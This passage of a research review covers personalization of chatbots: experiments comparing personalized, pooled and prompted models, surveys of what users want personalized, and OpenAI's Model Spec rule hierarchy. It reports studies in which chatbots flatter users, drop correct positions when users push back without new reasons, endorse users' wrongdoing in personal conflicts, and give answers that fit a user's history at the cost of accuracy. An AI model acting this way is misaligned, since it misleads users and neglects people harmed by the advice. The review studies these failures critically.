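The pooled models lost more than the separate ones on every dataset, so the name "personalization tax" is misleading. The loss seems to come from training on preferences that have little to do with safety or reasoning, and contradictory preferences may make it worse. Developers would still need to check for a loss with separate models, since even those lost ten points on safety after training on P-SOUPS.

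### Results with real people

The most informative experiment is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset, about 46 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** the unmodified model.
- **Pooled:** a model trained on everyone's ratings.
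- **Personalized:** a model trained on the same ratings, with a short learned code for each participant.
- **Prompted:** a model that received a written description of the participant.

After seeing one reply from each version, participants chose the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the base model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. This implies that participants choosing between only the personalized and pooled models would pick the personalized one about 53% of the time, which is close to the small advantage that Maerten and colleagues found for personalized images.

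After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model 5.8 points higher than the base model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points higher. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on people's ratings in general. The 1.5-point difference between the personalized and pooled models was statistically significant, but the difference in how participants ranked them was not.

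The gain may be small for several reasons. Replies in the original dataset were limited to about 50 words, which left little room for differences in length, detail or layout. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a prompt can reveal something about the person who writes it, so the pooled model may already have adapted to them. Changing tastes are a less likely reason, since 92% of participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still applied.

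The poor result for written descriptions is less informative. The prompted model gave the shortest replies, and participants strongly favoured longer ones, which explains most of its disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and did not optimize the prompts.

Two other studies report larger effects but don't isolate personalization. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 choices and then compared personalized answers with ordinary GPT-4o answers. They preferred the personalized ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Some of the changes might have pleased anybody, and also showing volunteers answers personalized for someone else could have tested this.

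In *FSPO* (2025), 50 people preferred a personalized model's answers to the base model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on diverse viewpoints 72% of the time. The model trained on diverse viewpoints seems to have been weaker than the base model, so the 72% result may not show that personalization beats a common standard. An automated evaluation of the same task gave a win rate of 82.6%, well above both results with people.

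Kirk and colleagues directly tested how well GPT-4o could simulate each participant, using their background and their own descriptions of their values and preferences. The simulated participants' overall ranking of the four models was close to the real one. But when GPT-4o was given a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

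GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model slightly above the personalized one, the reverse of the human result. Simulated users like these may be good enough to reject a bad model, but they can't reliably measure a gain as small as the one from personalization. Newer models may imitate people better.

### Finding out what a user wants

*Personalized RewardBench* shows that reward models are worse at working out what a user wants than at recognizing an answer that provides it. Each user in the benchmark has a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to their question should cover. An AI model wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them. A judge model that could read the rubric agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs.

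The benchmark's top score of 75.94% doesn't measure personalization, because the reward model (Gemini 3 Flash) received no rubric or other information about the user. The benchmark's paper suggests that personal rubrics partly overlap with what people generally want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, versus 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

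Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes. Among methods designed for personalization, PAL scored 49–51%, no better than guessing, and VPL scored 58–67%, compared with 58–61% for a pooled model with similar training. The test was harsh for these methods because the benchmark has only one question per user, and the researchers had to adapt methods that expect several.

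### How many choices are enough?

On simulated users, 10 to 30 choices are often enough. Real users probably need more because they are inconsistent. The repeated judgments of chatbot replies discussed earlier suggest that people pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. If so, each choice is only about (0.8 − 0.2)², or 36%, as informative as a perfectly consistent one, and a system would need almost three times as many, or roughly 30 to 80. This estimate is rough, but it fits the results for images. There was a clear gain for people with more than 60 choices, while in PAMELA, 15 ratings from each new user brought no clear benefit.

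Many people never supply that much data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that writes a profile of each user from their past choices. The profiles covered 59% of the training examples in PRISM but only 18% in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, because the other users had made too few choices. The profiles made AI judges significantly more accurate but improved trained reward models only slightly.

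A company may not be able to fill the gap by observing how people use its chatbot. In PRISM-X, the model that participants spoke to first and the one they wrote the most to matched the favourite they named only 30–39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

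## When do the effects of an output outweigh what its user prefers?

A system that learned a user's preferences perfectly would still do harm by following some of them. The user may prefer a false answer, or advice that hurts someone else, and the system may have created the preference itself. A common standard can guard against these problems, but it can also make everyone's outputs alike. It also won't protect accuracy if developers build it from the same preferences.

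### People rate assistants higher when they agree

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of five controversial topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research, with a version of GPT-5. Participants first answered four questions about their own opinion. They then chatted for three to five minutes with an assistant that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposal and to be outgoing or reserved.

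People were more satisfied with an assistant that shared their opinion, and rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Support for the proposal correlated with trust at 0.29 when the assistant argued in favour and at −0.24 when it argued against. These effects are moderate, since opinions explained less than a tenth of the variation in trust. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not help, and introverts rated the reserved assistant lower than extroverts did.

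The topics were matters of opinion, so the experiment doesn't show directly that people prefer falsehoods. It also had no neutral assistant, so we can't tell whether agreement raised the ratings or disagreement lowered them. Either way, a user with a false belief probably also dislikes being contradicted, and a system trained on that user's ratings would learn not to contradict them.

Participants found the agreeing assistants more persuasive, but their opinions moved further towards assistants that disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI models may be unusually persuasive when they disagree with someone. Chance probably explains part of the result, because people who happen to give extreme answers the first time tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even without a conversation. That shift counts as persuasion if the assistant disagreed and as the opposite if it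 agreed, and the study had no group that skipped the conversation.

Training can turn a mild liking for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for a chatbot trained to score well while staying close to its earlier behaviour:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

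Training makes the probability of each reply proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and β sets how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model originally agrees with it 30% of the time. If the reward model scores every agreeing reply half a point above every correction, the trained chatbot will agree 41% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 4. If the model originally agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 4 would raise this to just 7%. The effect is largest when the model originally gave both kinds of reply fairly often.

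Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level.

Pooled ratings can reward flattery even without personalization, as HUMAINE's votes did. The common standard for facts therefore has to come from evidence rather than from anyone's ratings.

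### Does knowing the user make answers worse?

Personalization may introduce factual errors. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models users' past conversations and then asked factual questions. Some models gave wrong answers that fitted the history, even though they had answered correctly without it. In a simulation, small language models played students who asked larger models, acting as teachers, about facts they didn't know. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher was personalized. However, real students might catch errors that a small model would miss, and even the largest teacher, Qwen 2.5 32B, is far less capable than current chatbots.

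*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports the more reassuring result that personalizing nine models with stored information about the user did not make any of them significantly more likely to agree with a wrong belief, and made one less likely to. Including the user's opinion in the prompt lowered the models' accuracy on philosophy questions, but by a similar amount without personalization (about 14 percentage points) and with it (about 15). However, personalization did increase emotional validation in open-ended conversations.

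Advice therefore seems more vulnerable than factual answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Stored user profiles produced the largest increases in overly affirming replies, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more affirming when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from the extra text in the prompt rather than from information about the user.

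An assistant that leans towards the user's view can still improve their decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own or after chatting with an AI model, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

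The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers asked for a prediction, 82% had expected the model to push people further apart. Its information probably mattered more than its flattery. With the more sycophantic model, people ended up about as far apart as those who decided alone.

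Participants also found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. This doesn't contradict Eder's results, because people may want some agreement but not an unlimited amount. But the tasks were one-off decisions that few people would have strong feelings about, so the reassuring result may not extend to a quarrel with a friend.

### Advice that affects someone else

A user's rating of an output leaves out the interests of everyone else it affects. If someone asks for help writing a public accusation against a colleague, the most damning draft may please the user most, but the rating won't reflect the harm to the colleague. Nor would a user's rating of instructions for committing fraud reflect the harm to the victims. Better personalization can make such outputs more harmful, because it fits them more closely to what the user wants and still leaves out the victim's interests.

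Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a less obvious case, advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

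The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model were about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again, so a consensus target based on users' ratings would reward sycophantic advice.

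In related experiments with imagined conflicts, making the reply sound less human or telling people it came from an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgments, so the content seems to matter more than the style. An earlier version of the article, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

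As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so the sycophantic model may have made people less willing to apologize, or the other model may have made them more willing. The study also measured whether people intended to apologize, not whether they did. Nobody heard the other side of the 800 real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologize.

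A sensible common standard would require the chatbot to consider how its advice affects other people, while letting the user choose the tone and make the final decision. It would be wrong for the standard to always take the absent person's side. For example, someone leaving a violent partner needs support rather than a reminder of how the partner might feel.

### When personalization changes the taste it serves

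Using an AI system can change a user's preferences, though personalization usually treats them as something to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences form. People often come to value an option more after choosing it over another, especially if their initial preference was weak. Asking about a preference can also shape it. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even if the odds are identical.

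Suppose a user picks brief answers 55% of the time, and the system then shows her only brief ones. If her preference moves a tenth of the remaining way towards what she sees each week, she will be picking brief answers 84% of the time after ten weeks. But if the system had misread her first few choices and shown her only detailed answers, she would be picking those 81% of the time. In both cases, a repeat test would show a strong and stable preference, which could mislead the developer into concluding that the system had correctly identified her preference from the start.

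High test-retest reliability among people who already use a personalized system is weak evidence that the system found their existing taste, because the system may have created the taste they now report consistently. This risk is probably greatest for outputs on which people have no firm preference at first, and some raters of chatbot replies seem to form their preferences on the spot.

Nobody has shown how large this effect is for chatbots. Kanwal and Tran report no new experiment, and much of the research they cite concerns single choices or other media. Some results suggest that people's views are fairly robust. Most PRISM-X participants still stood by the preferences they had written two years earlier. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others, so they did not seem more vulnerable to flattery. But frequent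 users may differ from other people in many ways, and neither study compared years of personalized use with years of ordinary use.

A change in taste isn't necessarily bad. People also acquire tastes from teachers and friends, and a common standard would shape tastes too, moving everyone in the same direction. Kanwal and Tran would judge an influence partly by whether it depends on manipulation and whether people endorse the result on reflection. Reflection is an imperfect test because the new taste may itself lead someone to approve of the change. Asking people beforehand what they want would help. A novelist who asks for harsh criticism in January may enjoy praise more by June, but her earlier request is better evidence of what she hoped to get from the system.

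### The costs of giving everyone the same thing

Someone who asks for a metaphor about time may be happy with a river. If a million people get the same river, variety is lost, but no single user's rating would reveal it. Doshi and Hauser found a similar conflict in 2024. Help from AI made individual writers' work more creative but reduced the variety of their work as a group.

Sameness between answers is harmless in some tasks and essential in others. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight categories by what could usefully differ between two answers.

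| Type of request | Example | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a definite solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach to the problem |
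| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or perspective |

A model could help a student by showing a second way to count the divisors of 196, but any answer other than nine would be an error.

To test these categories, the researchers had 22 annotators judge whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Half used their own idea of a meaningful difference, and the other half used the definition for the relevant category. There were 105 pairs, 15 for each category except mathematical problems, which the researchers left out because the annotators lacked the expertise. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the definitions are close to people's own ideas of a meaningful difference.

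The verdicts of AI judges that used the definitions also correlated well with those of the unguided human group, at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a standard measure of similarity in meaning and 0.63 for one based on vocabulary. (The article's introduction gives the last two figures as 0.81 and 0.67.) But the advantage came mostly from simpler categories. For creative writing, the standard measure of meaning scored 0.79, higher than two of the three AI judges.

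The annotators said only whether answers differed, not whether they wanted them to. The test is therefore better evidence for the definitions than for the claim that riddles should vary and facts should not, though few people would dispute that claim.

The categories are useful because a general request for diversity can produce wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues asked models for several different answers to questions with one correct answer, the models gave about two on average, of which at most one could be correct. When the researchers had models first identify the type of request and told them what could vary, three leading models of the time kept to one answer for these questions and still gave more varied answers to open-ended ones, with very little loss of quality.

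A consensus target is one likely cause of sameness, because training pushes the model toward the highest-scoring reply, but it may not be the main cause. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that training on preferences did not always reduce meaningful variety, although earlier studies had found less varied wording. Variety also isn't the same as personalization, since a chatbot could give every user a different riddle without knowing anything about them.

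A common standard can also turn a majority's habits into the norm. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, give the example of a user who asks, without naming a country, whether a contract is enforceable. A model that assumes US law may seem neutral to Americans but give a Kenyan user the wrong answer. The model should use the context to work out the country or, better, ask the user.

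When there is no correct answer, it is harder to judge whether people's choices should become more similar. The ordinary AI model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people's choices closer together in subjective tasks as well as objective ones. If generous and selfish people give more similar amounts to a stranger after talking to the same chatbot, they may have thought more carefully, or they may just have moved toward the amount the chatbot presented as normal. Participants felt more confident in their decisions, but that could happen in either case.

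### Three targets for political and moral questions

When a user asks whether the rich should pay more tax, a chatbot could give the same verdict it gives everyone, argue for the user's own view, or explain the main views fairly.

A single verdict is consistent and easy to audit, but a company would have to choose it, and it could influence millions of people at once. It works better for the factual parts of the question, such as how much money a past tax raised, and for moral questions on which a developer is prepared to take a stand, such as whether slavery was wrong.

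Arguing for the user's own view can be a legitimate service. Someone who asks for a speech in favour of a wealth tax wants an advocate and knows the speech will be one-sided. The situation is different when a system guesses the user's politics from stored information and adjusts its answer without saying so. Eder's results suggest that the user would trust such an answer more, though agreeing with the user doesn't make it more reliable.

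Users may struggle to notice this kind of adjustment. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models reasoned about open-ended questions with and without stored facts about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. The facts changed the values the models appealed to in their reasoning, even when the final answers still seemed plausible. Some of these changes may be improvements, since a disability can be relevant to career advice, but a user who sees only the answer can't tell which ones are.

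A fair account of the main views lets users compare arguments they might not have thought of. Such an account seems the best default when informed people disagree about values, provided the chatbot still helps users argue for their own side when they ask. Its drawbacks are longer answers and the risk of false balance. Eder's experiment had no balanced assistant, so it can't show whether people would trust one less than an assistant that agreed with them.

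A fair account is also of little use if the chatbot abandons it as soon as the user objects. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes a user who plans to put his whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The chatbot explains the risks, the user calls it too cautious without giving any new reason, and the chatbot then says that the plan makes sense.

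They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 conversations of this kind and GPT-4o on 100. After the user insisted, Claude moved towards the user's view 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%. The annotators classified 49% of Claude's changes of position as giving in to pressure and 18% as based on a good reason. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62% and 11%. Newer models have since replaced both.

The test was almost bound to find few good reasons for changing an answer, because the researchers wrote the user's second message to contain no new evidence or argument. In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was also broadly correct, so the AI could have improved its answer by moving towards it. The annotators also had to classify doubtful cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that their estimate of how often the AI gave in is therefore a minimum, but this rule should, if anything,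 make the estimate too high.

The models handled disagreement best when the facts were checkable, and worst on personal and professional matters. A common standard may therefore already work better for facts than for advice.

### A common floor or visible disagreement

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should stop treating human preferences as the target. They want an AI system to solve the user's problem as competently as possible while remaining accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Neither a user nor a majority could override these four goals. Within them, language, manners and other conventions could follow local custom. On real conflicts of values, such as economic growth against conservation, the system should present the range of reasonable views.

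Kazeev and Phan's floor also rules out lying for the user's own good, even though good effects can justify overriding the user's preference. A system judged only by results might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits helps patients stick to the treatment. Kazeev and Phan would let the system choose its emphasis carefully, as a good doctor does, but not say anything it represents internally as false.

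They defend the floor by pointing to widespread values that developers would not want to reproduce. For example, fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. They also note that 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but this is weaker evidence because people who believe this can still hate it.

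One objection is that public preferences have a democratic legitimacy that a floor written by experts lacks. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that preference data mostly reflects the annotators a company happened to hire. They would publish the floor and let people challenge it. Another objection is that the floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each goal can be checked against something other than popularity, such as accuracy against reality and competence against results.

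This reply works well for accuracy, but the floor doesn't exclude everything they want it to. They object to a system that leaves same-sex couples out of its answers in countries where most people disapprove of them, yet a story without such couples needn't be inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. To rule out that omission, they would need another principle, such as equal treatment, which is harder to check against an external fact.

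Vishwarupe and colleagues put more weight on keeping disagreement visible. They want a chatbot to acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, to point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change its position only for a good reason. They admit that people may disagree about what counts as one. One annotator might accept only published research, while another might also accept personal experience or Indigenous knowledge. They suggest reporting a range of judgments, stating whose standards the annotators used, or choosing annotators who resemble the system's users.

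Kazeev and Phan agree with Vishwarupe and colleagues that chatbots should not give in to pressure and should present several views on real conflicts of values. They differ more over how to respond to a user who wants help getting a job through a relative in government. Kazeev and Phan's floor rules out assisting with such favours, even where most people consider them normal. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that refusing to engage leaves a disagreement unaddressed, so their approach would favour discussing it openly. A chatbot could do both by explaining its objection and declining to help. The case for declining is strong because the better-qualified applicants who lose the job are not part of the conversation.

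In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people live well, but warn that this becomes paternalism if a company decides what a good life is. They propose that users and communities choose the goals, within safety limits, and that many institutions share the oversight. A user could, for example, ask a chatbot to hold her to her long-term plans, or just to follow instructions. This is a good answer to paternalism, but it doesn't solve harm to others. A user can consent to indulgent advice about her own diet, but she can't consent on her sister's behalf to indulgent advice about their quarrel.

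## What do users want personalized, and what do AI companies let them change?

Users tend to want personalized answers to questions that depend on their own circumstances, such as how to prepare for a job interview. They want personalization less often for art, even though tastes in art differ widely. AI companies generally set a few limits for everyone and let users change much of the style. They mostly justify this by citing users' freedom rather than evidence about how much people agree.

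### Which answers people want personalized

*Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 questions from a set of 60 and ticked the ones they wanted a personalized answer to. The researchers defined personalization as automatic changes based on what a chatbot already knows or has inferred about the user, so instructions in the prompt didn't count.

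The most popular choice was "What should I make for dinner tonight?", at 66%. A question about how to describe one's strengths and weaknesses in an interview was second, at 63%. Two simple questions about Python code came last, at 21%. About 400 people saw each question, so the margin of error is up to five points.

| Domain | Share of answers people wanted personalized |
|---|---|
| Travel | 56.5% |
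| Employment | 52.6% |
| Presentation | 50.8% |
| Relationships | 49.4% |
| Business and marketing | 45.8% |
| Entertainment | 43.9% |
| Health | 41.1% |
| Art | 39.6% |
| Education | 33.5% |
| Legal | 31.1% |
| Technology | 29.7% |

The study in which art ranked low and the Vienna study, in which about three quarters of lasting taste in abstract paintings was individual, asked about different things. The women in Vienna said how much they liked a picture, while people may ask a chatbot about art to get information. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for common interpretations of a painting's colour scheme, which has much the same answer whoever asks. A survey that asked people whether they wanted a picture for their living room matched to their taste might get a very different result.

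A good answer to the interview question, by contrast, depends on the applicant's actual strengths, so two people with identical tastes would still need different answers. Travel and employment questions also often depend on the user's circumstances, which could explain why they rank highest. Demand for personalization is therefore a poor measure of how much tastes differ.

People wanted personalization for 47.7% of subjective questions and 33.8% of objective ones. For objective questions, they may want an explanation at their level or an answer that takes their situation into account, rather than different facts.

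The survey's wording and format probably lowered all these figures. It defined wanting personalization as wanting an answer "different from what others might receive", but someone who wants a dinner suggestion that suits them may not care whether a neighbour gets the same one. A box left blank also counted as a preference for the generic answer, and leaving it blank took no effort.

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to write a rule telling the chatbot when to personalize. The most common theme, in 22% of the rules, was not to personalize answers about work, though 9% of participants wanted personalization only for work. Another 18% mentioned food and 11% entertainment. The survey gave two sample rules, one about food and one about work, which makes these figures less informative. Many of the other answers were too vague to follow, such as a request to personalize wherever "a unique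 response is required".

An on/off switch doesn't let users choose which questions get personalized answers. More than half of each demographic group said they would turn on each of the four kinds of personalization that the researchers described, yet participants wanted it for only about 42% of the questions. Someone who turns on personalization to get better dinner ideas may also get personalized answers to legal questions, where they would rather have the standard answer.

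### What chatbots actually recommended

To compare these wishes with what chatbots do, Wang and colleagues asked another 800 people, half using ChatGPT and half using Google's Gemini, to paste 13 questions into their own accounts with personalization turned on. Seven questions overlapped with the survey, and each of these asked for five recommendations.

The researchers measured personalization as the average share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, both chatbots personalized film recommendations more than users wanted, and cuisine and dating app recommendations less than users wanted.

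The cuisine result is convincing because the answers were so uniform. ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 users who got an answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to only four, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one.

The film result is much weaker because the measure captures how varied the suggestions are, not how well they fit the user. A chatbot that picked five films at random from a list of 500 would score well over 90% without using any information about the user. There are far more well-known films than cuisines, so chance alone would make film suggestions more varied. Wang and colleagues could have estimated this effect by having people ask the same question twice. They found that film suggestions varied little by gender or race, which is consistent with much of the variety being random.

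It is also unclear what would count as a match between the survey and the field study. If half of users wanted personalized films, the two percentages would agree when those users each got five unusual suggestions and everyone else got the standard five. They would also agree if the chatbot gave the unusual films to the wrong half.

ChatGPT made such mistakes when recommending dating apps. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of its 77 queer users. A system that personalizes this badly can give varied answers and still leave most users worse off than a good common answer would.

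### Do people like personalization once they see it?

Of the ChatGPT users in the study, 68% had never heard of its memory feature, including more than half of those with stored memories. After looking at their memories, 91% said they would use the feature, but at the end of the study only 26% chose to keep personalization on. For Gemini, which personalized answers using people's search history, 27% chose to keep it on.

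The two questions were quite different, so the gap between the answers may overstate how much people changed their minds. The last question asked whether people wanted instructions for turning personalization off, which may have suggested that turning it off was sensible. Some participants had also turned it on only because the study required it. The result is a reason to doubt that people who leave personalization on have really chosen it, but it doesn't show that three quarters of users dislike it.

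A small payment also made people more willing to share private information. Among users with stored memories, 21% agreed to share them with the researchers for nothing and 44% for an extra $0.40. The memories included health histories, drug use and details about friends and children. The friends and children had not consented, so the user's consent doesn't settle whether a chatbot should store details about them.

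### Stereotyped answers and generic ones

Black participants and women worried more than White participants and men about getting stereotyped answers, and also about getting generic ones. Wang and colleagues call this the personalization double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. If a Black user turns personalization on, the chatbot may use her race to guess what she wants, but if she turns it off, she gets defaults that may suit a typical White user better.

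Some people want a chatbot to consider their demographic group. Fifty-six percent of women wanted their gender considered in advice on an outfit for a summer wedding, and 36% of Black participants wanted their race considered in a poem about identity and belonging. But these preferences don't carry over to subjects such as loans. Gemini gave men and women significantly different suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods. Some preliminary evidence suggested that the cards recommended to men had slightly higher fees and the neighbourhoods slightly higher incomes. US law restricts housing and credit advertising that discriminates by sex, though it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's recommendations.

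Experiments with invented users can greatly exaggerate stereotyping. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence asking GPT-4o mini to keep in mind that the user was Black, it recommended *Black Panther* every time. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users got that recommendation, though half were Black. Part of the difference may come from the added sentence, which sounds like a request to use race in the recommendation.

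The double bind is hardest to avoid when a system relies on demographics. Demographics only weakly predict an individual's preferences, so a system that guesses from race or gender risks offending people for a small gain in accuracy. Learning from a person's own choices is safer, although those choices can also reveal their group. For dinner suggestions, a chatbot could offer everyone a wider range of cuisines, which requires no personal data.

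### Truthfulness, warmth and guardrails

People may also want things from AI that a list of 60 questions can't reveal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short instructions that the 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset wrote for an imaginary AI model. One researcher sorted all the instructions by the values they mentioned, and a second checked a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.49), so small differences between the figures mean little.

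Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Only 12% asked for some form of customization, and about 1% rejected it. These figures reflect what came to mind first, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may still care about it. The question also asked for principles that the AI should follow in every task, which probably discouraged people from asking for personalization.

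People meant different things by truthfulness. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, some wanted citations or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular, and some of them saw political correctness as an obstacle to it.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture these differences. That seems right for how an answer presents its evidence, but many of the requests are compatible. In one answer, a chatbot can cite its sources, describe a serious minority view and admit when it is unsure. The conflict arises when someone wants an unpopular claim treated as true despite strong evidence against it.

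Their check of 50 PRISM conversations gives another reason not to rely on ratings for facts. Twelve of the AI replies they examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the reply with the most mistakes. The models date from 2023, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones, but people who want accurate answers can still fail to recognize them.

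People disagreed more openly about other values, such as human-likeness. Of the 229 people who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Some asked for warmth and emotional support, while others found a humanlike chatbot creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Human-likeness is a good candidate for personalization because one user's choice of tone usually affects nobody else, but a lonely user may become dependent on a chatbot that acts like a friend.

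People also disagreed about guardrails, or limits on what an AI will produce. Of the 162 people who mentioned them, 65% were in favour, 23% were against and 11% had mixed feelings. Some critics objected to censorship in general, but others had narrower complaints, such as a chatbot flagging their own fiction. A developer could fix these narrower problems by making its filters more accurate, without letting users remove limits that protect other people.

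There was much more agreement that an AI should not push its opinions on users or be biased, with 265 people holding this view and only 12 wanting the opposite. But they disagreed about which way AI was biased. Some complained about a Western or Eurocentric viewpoint and others about a "woke" one. People may therefore agree that an AI should be neutral and still dispute whether a given answer is neutral.

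Many participants also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. One wanted no abusive language unless a user explicitly asked for it. A written set of rules can record this distinction, unlike choices between two replies.

### What OpenAI fixes and what users can change

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec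 Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

This is a form of bounded personalization with several levels of rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the basic hierarchy unchanged:

- **Root-level rules** come only from the Spec itself, and neither developers nor users can override them. The new version emphasizes preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law.
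- **User-level rules** apply unless the user explicitly asks for something else. The rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions and tell the user about them moved to this level in October.
- **Guidelines** are weaker defaults that the context alone can override.

The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats the default against swearing as a guideline that a user can override implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

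OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style in October. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. That fits the evidence that people disagree about warmth and human-likeness. But Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious, and that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. He has a point, since a user who wants a colder tone isn't asking for a model that cares less about people. Care remains one of the five values, which may preserve some of what he fears OpenAI has lost.

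The new version also has detailed rules on using information about a user. As Cornelißen describes them, a model should not use information just because it is available or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The caution about single requests makes sense, given how often people change their choices.

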